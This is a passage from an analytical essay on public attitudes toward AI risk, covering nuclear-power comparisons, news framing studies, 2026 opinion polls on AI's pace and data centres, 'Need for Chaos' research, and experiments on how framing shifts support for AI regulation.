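Suppose a government required three months of tests before anyone could launch an AI that would end all disease and ageing on the day of its release. About 15 million people would die during the tests, or 0.19% of the world's population. For people alive today, the tests would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a fifth of a percentage point. In practice a smaller reduction would be enough, since new medicines need trials and factories, so many of those 15 million would die even without the tests.

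### Nuclear power and the price of caution

Cochrane's other example is nuclear power, which he says policymakers destroyed by steering it. It is the best-known case in which caution may have led to more deaths. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths, far more than the toll of its worst accident, Chernobyl. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people it exposed most heavily, and estimates for the whole of Europe reach tens of thousands. Voters and regulators worried about rare, frightening accidents and gave too little weight to the smoke from the coal plants that kept running.

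Government steering wasn't necessarily the problem. In the 1970s the French government directed a huge programme of reactor building, and France soon got most of its electricity from nuclear power. In other countries, high building costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also held reactors back.

Nuclear power also differs from advanced AI in the size of its worst accident. Chernobyl was a disaster, but people could measure the harm, evacuate the area and improve other reactors. A regulator could compare reactors with coal because both kinds of harm were limited. If AI's worst accident is also limited, Cochrane's comparison holds, and slow approval could easily do more harm than good. If AI could cause extinction, the better comparison is with nuclear weapons, and governments have good reasons to control the enriched uranium that both bombs and many reactors use. In a 2023 talk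 summarised by Markus Academy (2023), Jones said AI is fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its potential benefits are also enormous.

The lesson of nuclear power therefore applies to some safety measures much more than others. A rule that kept an accurate diagnostic tool out of hospitals for five years could repeat the mistake, because the tool's errors would harm one patient at a time and doctors could correct them. Requiring outside auditors to check whether a company can shut down its most capable systems would delay very few diagnoses, and is meant to prevent accidents that might leave no one alive to learn from them.

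## What the public hears about AI and how much risk it accepts

Few people will read Jones's model or Bostrom's tables of waiting times. Most learn about AI from the news, social media and their own use of it. Talk of creative destruction can have changed how much risk the public accepts only if the public has heard it.

### What the news says

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied what lessons journalists draw from AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Keywords such as "risk", "safety" and "responsibility" counted as caution, and keywords such as "progress", "growth" and "opportunity" counted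 as innovation.

The published coefficients imply that about 58% of North American articles had at least one cautionary keyword, compared with 47% in the Middle East, 42% in India and 39% in China. North American articles were also more likely to stress greed and exploitation, and less likely to stress prosperity and cooperation. The list of cautionary keywords is broad, since it includes "trust" and "transparency", which could easily be themes of a positive article.

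Piper and Pearman attribute most of the regional difference to a general habit of gloomy reporting in North America. When they compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their published prompts asked the models how a story represents AI, not how gloomy it is overall. A story about AI cheating people out of their savings is negative about AI and cautionary for the same reason, so adjusting for sentiment also removes much of the caution.

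Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a larger and looser collection of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and sorted the words into topics. They also interviewed 44 people who work with AI, 13 of them twice. They found that the moral argument centred on whether to slow AI down or speed it up, but they didn't count how much of the material favoured caution. Interviewees who discussed this argument tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, rarely both.

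All the economic versions of the argument need both the losses and the gains. But when Altman claims that whole classes of jobs will go while the world gets much richer, people can easily hear only about the lost jobs or only about the wealth. One interviewee, Deepak, used the Industrial Revolution, the optimists' favourite historical example, as a warning. He said it had ruined India's flourishing textile industry within a few decades, and he feared that a few AI companies could now manipulate the whole world.

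A few interviewees came closer to the welcome claim. Richard said in 2021 that the most ethical thing people could do was "to perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence", without saying it had to be human. But Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn events about AI, so these remarks don't show what newspaper readers think.

Neither team looked for the idea of renewal through destruction. None of Piper and Pearman's keywords means clearing something away, so they would probably have used "innovation" or "adaptation" to classify an article whose writer hoped AI would improve universities by wrecking them. The closest topic that Anthis and colleagues published is a group of tweets about change in which "disrupt" is a typical word. Ordinary audiences therefore probably hear a good deal about both progress and danger, but seldom hear that the danger brings the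 progress.

Both collections stop in 2024 and leave out podcasts and video, where investors like Andreessen speak at length. The news has also changed since then. By October 2026, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

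### Too fast or too slow

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, 8% thought development was too slow, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. In an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, on 9–11 May, 71% thought the pace was too fast and 2% too slow (YouGov, 2026).

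The 8% and 2% figures are the closest these polls come to measuring the share of accelerationists, and they are probably too high. Someone with an incurable illness might want faster AI without wanting anything to collapse. Still, 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people, easily enough for an active movement.

A person who thinks AI is moving too fast doesn't necessarily want the government to slow it down. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults directly about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 67% favoured it while 16% opposed it. But the full question, printed in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), begins "Some experts have proposed" and describes the pause as lasting until stronger regulations are in place. It doesn't mention China or any medicines that a pause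 might delay.

*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which presents a poll by the Future of Life Institute, reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute is an advocacy group that called for a pause in 2023, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but the result is similar to Verasight's.

People can call every priority important when they rate each one separately, so questions that make them choose are more useful. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, published as *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% chose safety and 12% innovation when asked which they prioritise more.

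Other polls from that autumn had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Most voters told Reuters and Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

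Most of these questions lump job losses together with human extinction. The AP-NORC poll comes closest to separating them. In that poll, about as many people wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. None of these questions offers a benefit in return for a stated risk, as Jones's model does, so they show which way people lean but not how much risk they would accept.

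### Whether people expect renewal

The by-product claim depends on a forecast that new work and shared gains will follow the losses. The National Science Foundation asked Americans about the first part of this forecast in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003. The question was whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Researchers asked the same question about "automation and AI" in 2018. *Trend across time* reports that agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, while "don't know" had risen by 18. Disagreement must therefore have fallen too, by about six points.

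So by 2018 people had become less sure, but not more pessimistic. Even the rise in uncertainty is doubtful, because the National Science Foundation had interviewed people by telephone and the 2018 survey was online, where it may be easier to answer "don't know".

The 2018 survey also included a small experiment directly relevant to creative destruction. The researchers randomly assigned people to be asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or about no particular period. People who expect destruction first and renewal later should be more likely to agree when the period is 50 years. Agreement did rise slightly with longer periods, but the differences could have been due to chance. Either few Americans expected automation to do harm first and good later, or they didn't pay much attention to the period.

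Opinion has since become much gloomier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on telephone interviews held from 19 to 23 March with 1,397 adults.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| AI will increase the number of jobs | 13% | 7% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
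| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

Only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. This doesn't seem to have made many Americans keen on AI, though losses ought to be easier to accept when people expect others to bear them.

In YouGov's May poll, 64% also thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Those who did expect shared gains were mostly optimistic about AI's long-term effects (55%), and those who didn't were mostly pessimistic (69%). This is a correlation, and optimistic people may answer both questions optimistically. But it suggests that many Americans could accept the economists' argument in principle and still reject it for AI, because they don't believe the winners will share the gains.

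Health care is the exception to public pessimism about AI. Quinnipiac found people almost evenly split on whether AI would do more harm than good in health care (45% to 43%), but they expected harm in education by 64% to 27%. In Jones's model, too, medical progress was a much better reason than growth for accepting risk.

### Who might accept more risk

Republicans are the most obvious candidates, since their president has resisted slowing AI down. But the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question asked. The table's second-to-last column comes partly from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

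| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 49% | 28% |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% |

Republicans are much less alarmed about AI than Democrats, but nearly as likely to put safety first. Yet more Republicans thought Trump gave priority to innovation (42%) than to safety (28%).

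The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 14 points lower in September than in May, while the Democrats' share hardly changed. Perhaps Republicans were following Trump, but the two polls came from different organisations with different methods, so the drop may not be real. If they were following him, the drop is not evidence that talk of creative destruction influenced them, because Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage.

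Men are more tolerant of AI than women. In the Quinnipiac poll, 40% of men were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 31% of women, and 32% of men were very concerned, compared with 44% of women. Income makes a bigger difference. In households earning more than $200,000 a year, 52% were excited, compared with 29% in those earning less than $50,000. This is what one would expect if people judge a disruption partly by whether they are likely to benefit from it.

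Familiarity with AI seems to strengthen both excitement and concern, though people rated their own knowledge. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were excited and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Young adults come closest to believing the by-product claim. In YouGov's May poll, 45% of people under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over. But 60% of the under-30s were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on, so some of them must both expect the gains and worry about the losses. A majority doubted that everyone would benefit, and 64% thought AI was moving too fast.

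Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic about jobs than older people. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z, which it defines as people born between 1997 and 2008, was the most likely generation to expect fewer jobs (81%). But CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults that May and found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect this.

*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 whom Axios and Generation Lab surveyed between 29 July and 4 August. Of these, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. That group includes people who were uncomfortable then and still are, so the figure doesn't show that most young people accept AI. In the same poll, 3% thought they had lost a job to AI and another 24% knew someone who had. These two figures are compatible, because if 3% have lost a job this way and each person knows ten others well enough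 to hear about it, about 26% would know at least one person who has. But people who lose jobs often can't tell whether AI was the reason, and Talev notes that research suggests the true number is smaller.

Surveys have generally found people in Asia more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America, which matches the regional pattern in Piper and Pearman's articles. Hopeful news may make readers more hopeful, but decades of fast growth in China and India, in which new technology went with rising incomes, could explain both the hopeful news and the public's optimism.

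### Disillusioned people and faster AI

Someone who thinks the country's institutions are beyond repair might like the prospect of AI breaking them. Plenty of Americans are disillusioned enough for this to matter. *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) reports that 9% of 18- to 29-year-olds in Harvard's autumn poll thought the country was headed in the right direction. In the same poll, 27% expected to be worse off than their parents and 25% expected to be better off.

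The polls suggest that this disillusion mostly extends to AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The fall was especially large among young adults.

A stronger test would compare the same people's answers on institutions and on AI, but the AP-NORC poll already limits what such a test could find. In that poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Even if all of the 8% trusted neither party, they would make up only about a fifth of that group. A link between distrust and wanting faster AI could still exist in a small minority, such as people who score high on the Need for Chaos, a survey measure of the wish to tear down the existing order.

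Some young people may want upheaval of a different kind. In the Axios poll, 68% had a positive or neutral view of socialism, compared with 47% for capitalism. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, thought they might see socialism as a radical way "to shake things up". People who want to shake up capitalism have little reason to support the largest technology companies.

### Opposition to data centres

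Some of the burdens of AI development fall on the towns that host data centres. By October 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major political races, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

Quinnipiac found in March that people opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June found 60% to 24%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49% opposed new ones in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they are opposed, but a town that turns away a data centre gives up construction work and tax revenue. Among supporters in the Quinnipiac poll, 77% gave job creation as a reason and 53% gave tax revenue, so some opponents might change their minds if a real project offered enough of either.

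These polls are also poor evidence about fear of AI itself, because the reasons people gave are objections they might also make to other industrial sites, such as a paper mill. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac gave opponents of data centres only three reasons to choose from, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone who opposed a data centre because of what its computers might do could not give that reason.

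The polls do suggest that many people would refuse to bear a local cost for a distant benefit. Suppose a data centre would add 10 dollars a month to the bills of 10,000 households, or 1.2 million dollars a year in total, and would pay the town 5 million a year in tax. A voter who accepted the by-product claim could vote for it and ask the council to refund the increase out of the tax. If she didn't expect the refund, she would have good reason to vote against the data centre, even if she believed the whole economic argument.

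## The wish to tear down the system

Some people tell researchers that they would like to see society burn. Unlike opponents of data centres, who usually want to keep their town as it is, they seem a natural audience for the idea that AI will sweep away the present order. Political scientists have devised a way to count them.

### What the scale measures

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, call this attitude the Need for Chaos, meaning a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. To measure it, they showed 11 statements to 1,004 American adults and kept the seven that fitted together best. Some are about society, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground", and others are about destruction in general, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things".

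People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers and often convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who answers 4 every time scores 0.5. The average score in that sample was 0.17.

Petersen and his co-authors think this wish arises when people who care a great deal about status feel pushed aside. Someone who likes to dominate and is near the top of society has good reason to defend the existing hierarchy. If the same person loses status and sees no way to regain it, destroying the hierarchy may seem more promising than trying to rise within it. On this theory, the Need for Chaos depends on circumstances as well as personality.

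The researchers tested the theory in eight surveys of 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. In one survey, people who would take big risks for status scored higher on the scale, but only if they also felt lonely or saw themselves as low in society. In another, people scored higher if they felt they were personally losing their deserved place, but not if they felt their group was losing its place.

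These surveys can't show whether losing status makes people want chaos or whether people who already hate the system are quicker to feel cheated. The theory has also become harder to refute, because it now predicts high scores at both ends of society. In an interview for Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux said that people who feel low in status scored higher in surveys during the 2024 election, but so did people who feel high in status. He thinks people at the top fear losing their advantage, which may be true.

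The evidence on rumours is firmer. Most partisans prefer rumours that hurt the other side, but high scorers were willing to share damaging stories about both parties. In one story, Barack Obama was running a shadow government, and in another, a Republican tax law stopped Medicare from paying for cancer treatment. High scorers said they chose stories that would stir people up against groups they disliked or amuse their friends. They were slightly less likely than others to choose a story because they thought it was true.

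### Destroyers and rebuilders

A high score can mean different things. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the seven statements to about 12,250 people in four countries and used a statistical method to group them by their pattern of answers. The figures below are average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to four of the statements, shortened here.

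| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions can't be fixed, so we should start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 5.69 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 6.11 |
| I get a kick out of natural disasters abroad | 1.15 | 2.06 | 6.05 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 6.57 |

The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, most strongly with the one about destroying beautiful things. Rebuilders partly agreed with tearing down institutions but had almost no interest in destruction for its own sake. A fourth group, Medium Chaos, gave answers near the middle for every statement.

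| Country | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 10% | 17% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| Canada | 66% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Australia | 60% | 11% | 21% | 8% |

Rebuilders hold a view close to the cleansing claim, since they want something better to follow the destruction. The High Chaos group's view is closer to the welcome claim. News reports describe 15% of Americans as wanting chaos, but that figure combines the two groups, and most of the 15% are Rebuilders.

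Arceneaux says Rebuilders don't want to hurt anyone, and their answers mostly support him. American Rebuilders rated their likelihood of joining an illegal protest, on a scale from 0 to 10, about half a point higher than the Low Chaos group did, after adjustment for age, politics and personality. The High Chaos group rated theirs almost three points higher. But none of the seven statements is directly about violence. The closest describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster kills most of humanity so that a few people can start again. Rebuilders averaged 3.48 on it, far above the Low Chaos group's 1.30.

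The newest test of the scale, *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026), also found a strong link between enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild. Among 817 German speakers, the two attitudes were separate but had a correlation of 0.64. People with higher overall scores were much more likely to think political violence can be justified.

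### Do people mean what they answer?

Anyone who ticks "strongly agree" for every item as a joke gets the highest possible score. The Medium Chaos group shows how much careless or joking answers can matter. Its members tended to choose the middle answer on other questions too, and those in the United States and Britain tended to admit that they don't always take surveys seriously. Yet the Americans in the group rated themselves 1.7 points more likely to join an illegal protest than the Low Chaos group did, a much bigger gap than the one between the Rebuilders and the Low Chaos group.

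Joke answers distort other online surveys too. In a 2022 Pew Research Center poll of volunteers, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

The German results raise the same doubt about the High Chaos group, which averaged about 6.1 out of 7. If even 3% of Bertrams and Krispenz's participants had belonged to it, about 25 people should have scored around 6, but the highest score was 5.29. This may be because the sample was not representative, or because German speakers are less destructive. But Bertrams and Krispenz also removed people who failed an attention check or admitted they weren't serious, so some of the High Chaos group elsewhere may well have been joking.

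However, the scores were fairly stable when 681 of the German speakers answered again about three weeks later, with a correlation of 0.76 between their two scores.

Even sincere answers may not predict what people do. Kunst, Gundersen and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to identify the psychological factors associated with conspiracy theory*, compared the questionnaire answers of 2,506 American Twitter users with 7.7 million of their posts, replies, reposts and likes. They used AI to judge whether each one supported any of six conspiracy theories about Covid-19. Some traits predicted support, but the Need for Chaos did not. High scorers were slightly less likely to support the theory that someone was deliberately misleading the public about the virus, though this could have been due to chance. The users who spread these theories tended to be older, whereas high scorers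 tend to be young.

This tests the rumour surveys only indirectly, because Covid-19 theories are a different kind of story. Kunst and colleagues also adjusted for related traits, such as a tendency to reject what experts say, which could hide part of the effect. But their study is the best evidence on behaviour, and it suggests that many people who say they want to watch the world burn do little about it, at least online.

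### Trust in Elon Musk

After someone set fire to a Tesla dealership in Las Vegas in March 2025, Musk replied to a video of the fire, "Some people just want to watch the world burn." Researchers at the University of Delaware had just found that people who say they feel this way trusted Musk more than other people did.

*A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,600 American adults conducted between 27 February and 5 March. People who scored high on need for chaos had more trust in Donald Trump and in Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and less trust in journalists, the federal government and people in general. These differences remained after adjustment for party, ideology, race, gender and education.

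High scorers can't explain all of Musk's support. Young and Arceneaux put them at less than 15% of Americans, while *New Research from UD’s Center for Political Communication Shows Little Public Trust* (Young, 2025) reports that 25% of the public trusted Musk a lot or a great deal. Even if every high scorer had trusted him that much, at least two-fifths of his supporters would have been other people. Trust also differed sharply by party, with 53% of Republicans trusting him that much, compared with 3% of Democrats.

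The Delaware survey used only four of the seven statements and left out the ones about foreign disasters and beautiful things. Bertrams and Krispenz group three of the four under rebuilding, so the result probably reflects people who want to start again more than people who enjoy destruction.

People who feel cheated by the system trust the richest man in the world, perhaps because they trust whoever seems to be attacking the institutions they dislike. Arceneaux told Science News that high scores were not linked to voting for Trump in 2016 or 2020. Preliminary findings showed a link in 2024, he said, but "we don't know what changed."

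Trust in Musk is a poor indicator of what these people think about AI, because he signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development and founded an AI company the same year.

### A gamble with six million jobs

Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, tested whether high scorers prefer the most destructive option. They ran an experiment with 2,704 Americans in May 2023, during a dispute over the government's debt limit, and repeated it with 3,002 that autumn, when a government shutdown was looming. Participants imagined that the outcome would affect six million jobs and chose between two deals. Half read about jobs saved and half about jobs lost.

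| Wording | Deal A | Deal B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 2 million jobs saved | One-third chance of saving all 6 million, two-thirds chance of saving none |
| Losses | 4 million jobs lost | One-third chance of losing none, two-thirds chance of losing all 6 million |

Both rows offer the same choice, because saving two million jobs out of six million means losing the other four million. The gamble also saves two million on average:

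$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 2 \text{ million}.$$

The wording still made a big difference. In both studies, 67% took the certain deal when they read about gains, but 59% in May and 61% in the autumn took the gamble when they read about losses. This fits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. Losses hurt people more than equal gains please them, so they settle for a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss.

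The wording had less effect on people with higher scores, and at the top of the scale the effect reversed. Fitz and colleagues estimated that people with the highest possible score were 20 points less likely to gamble when they read about losses than when they read about gains. In the autumn study, the difference was 19 points.

They suggest that high scorers feel they have already lost out. To them, every outcome in the "jobs saved" version looks at least as good as the present, so the chance of a big win is tempting. In the "jobs lost" version, every outcome looks as bad as the present or worse, so it makes sense to limit the damage. Someone who only wanted to destroy everything should have preferred the gamble in both versions.

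That explanation is plausible, but Fitz and colleagues didn't measure anyone's reasons. Someone who enjoys destruction might also have liked a deal that was certain to destroy four million jobs.

The reversal was statistically significant only for people who scored 0.9 or more, which requires an average answer of at least 6.4 out of 7. Even the High Chaos group in the four-country study averaged less than that. The estimate for the top of the scale therefore rests on few people and on the assumption that the effect of the wording changes steadily as scores rise. But two separate samples gave nearly the same result, and joke answers wouldn't easily produce it, because people who ignored the question would choose the same way whatever the wording.

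### What this could mean for talk about AI

No published study seems to have tested whether high scorers want faster AI or oppose safety measures, so any link is inferred from their answers about jobs, rumours and trust.

When people hear upheaval presented as a gain, they face a choice between gambling on a big prize and taking the smaller but surer one that slower, more regulated development might offer. If they treat that choice like the one about jobs, such talk should appeal to the highest scorers and put off nearly everyone else. Suppose 50 people in an audience of 1,000 are top scorers, and the others respond as Fitz's participants did on average. Changing the message from losses to gains would win over about 10 of the 50 but lose about 250 of the other 950. For most audiences, accelerationists would do better to warn of what people will lose without faster AI, as Andreessen does when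 he says that people will die if AI is delayed.

The comparison is loose. Fitz's participants chose between two deals that were equally good on average, and they knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for AI. People may also choose differently when their own jobs are at stake.

It isn't clear that high scorers would see faster AI as a gain. If the theory about status is right, they mainly want a better position for themselves. They might welcome AI if they expect it to ruin the people who look down on them, but they might equally expect it to take their jobs and enrich a few companies in San Francisco. American Rebuilders were also less favourable to the free market than the Low Chaos group, which gives little reason to think they would want the government to leave AI companies alone.

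If high scorers treat AI as they treat politics, they may spread hostile stories about both AI companies and their critics. A researcher who saw only their attacks on safety campaigners could easily mistake high scorers for accelerationists.

Adding the seven statements to an ordinary poll about AI would help, but the poll could detect only a large difference. In a survey the size of AP-NORC's, about 107 people would belong to the High Chaos group. If 20% of them thought AI was developing too slowly, they would clearly differ from all adults, 8% of whom think so, but at 12% the gap could easily be due to chance.

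## Experiments on whether framing changes support for AI safety measures

Fitz and colleagues changed which deal most people chose by describing the same jobs as saved or lost, but they didn't ask about AI. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether talk of creative destruction changes support for AI safety measures.

Atkinson (2026), of the American technology think tank ITIF, argues in *Creative Destruction With Compassionate Support, or a Null Set?* that creative destruction drives growth but displaces workers, and that governments should help those workers rather than stop the process. Researchers have tested parts of this argument: that losses come with gains, that regulation costs growth, that technology doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and that politicians shouldn't let fear hold technology back.

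### A speech about "misplaced fears"

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the whole argument in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They randomly gave each person an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, or no speech.

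In the optimistic speech, the politician predicts higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promises that "the march of technology is not stopped because of misplaced fears". In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicts fewer jobs and lower wages and promises to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician combines the two and calls the outcome uncertain.

All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows each speech's effect in percentage points.

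| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |

The optimistic speech slightly reduced support for intervention, but even this effect is doubtful. Support fell by 5.7 points in the United States and by an uncertain 2.4 points in Germany, with no effect in Italy. In a simpler test that doesn't adjust for people's backgrounds, the effect across the three countries together could be due to chance.

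The speech also differs from creative destruction, because the politician promises gains without admitting any losses. The balanced speech includes both gains and losses, and it increased support for intervention. That result doesn't quite count against Atkinson's argument either, because the politician in the balanced speech lacks Atkinson's certainty about the gains.

Someone who wants politicians to "intervene" could want them to subsidise AI. The optimistic speech raised support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.3 points. But among respondents who said they had paid attention, it also raised support for constraints on big technology companies (stronger regulation of AI and social media, and the breaking up of monopolies) by 2.4 points, about as much as the pessimistic speech did. Perhaps just thinking about the subject made people want more constraints.

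### Telling people about gains, costs and jobs

People find job losses fairer when they hear that gains come with them. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a manufacturer that brings in new technology. One group read only that up to 150 people would become unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another read that prices could fall and that some jobs would disappear while others appeared. A third saw tables with figures for these changes.

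People who read only about the losses rated the fairness of the firm's decision an average of 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.68 for those who read the vague account of gains and losses and 3.37 for those who saw figures. Yet the three groups gave nearly the same answers about eight government policies, including retraining, a basic income, guaranteed jobs and a tax on automation.

The vague account may have worked best because people imagined better numbers than the tables showed. On average, the tables showed prices falling by about 21%, 67 new high-skilled jobs and 100 fewer low-skilled ones. But people who saw the tables also learned that the remaining low-skilled workers would take a pay cut, which the vague account didn't mention, so the figures may not be the reason. If the figures are the reason, talk of creative destruction should be most persuasive when nobody says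 how many jobs will be lost.

Support for regulation weakens more easily when people hear about its possible drawbacks. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Everyone rated six policies, such as giving trade unions more power to decide whether firms adopt new technologies. Some people read only the policy. Others also read about whom it could protect, such as older and less educated workers, its possible drawbacks, or both. For the union policy, the drawbacks were lower growth and a country "less economically competitive compared to other countries".

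Reading about the cost lowered support, and reading about the workers raised it slightly. Support also fell among people who read both arguments. The results were very similar in all five countries.

This experiment is the best evidence that an economic argument can turn people against rules on technology, but the policies it tested were about workplaces, delivery apps and online shops. A law that protects translators from software deliberately limits access to cheap translation, so people can easily believe it has an economic cost. A law that requires companies to test AI for dangerous abilities could also save money by preventing an accident, and participants didn't have to weigh that possibility.

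Evidence can also change people's belief that technology won't destroy jobs overall. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people of working age in the United States and Germany in early 2019. They told one randomly chosen group about a study of 17 countries in which robots had not reduced the total hours that people worked. This lowered the group's worry about unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of worry to the 44th.

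The same reassuring information had no consistent effect on what people wanted governments to do. People who already expected technology to make human work more valuable became less supportive of help for workers and the poor, while those with neutral expectations became slightly more supportive. Pessimists didn't change their policy views, even though they had become less worried about unemployment.

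Bad news about automation can also fail to change policy views. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce. Some versions gave no cause for the layoffs, and others attributed them to machines. Readers told that machines were the cause became more worried about technology's effect on American workers. But their average support for retraining and financial help, for taxing and regulating firms, and for limits on trade and immigration changed by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The survey could detect changes of about 0.13 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

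### Messages about AI's benefits and dangers

In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 American adults. One group read a made-up news article of around 400 words about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a version about the harm AI could do in the same areas. A third read only a short definition of AI.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI further by 0.24 points, while the article about harm lowered it by 0.67. The article about harm also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article about benefits didn't reduce support for regulation, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This could only remove people from the two groups given an article, so the groups may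 have differed slightly in patience as well as in what they read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, reported that good news lowers support for regulation. They gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment, or no text. The positive text described how AI saves energy in buildings, and the negative one described how much electricity AI consumes. People then rated their beliefs and their support for various policies on scales from −100 to 100.

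| Outcome | Average with no text | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

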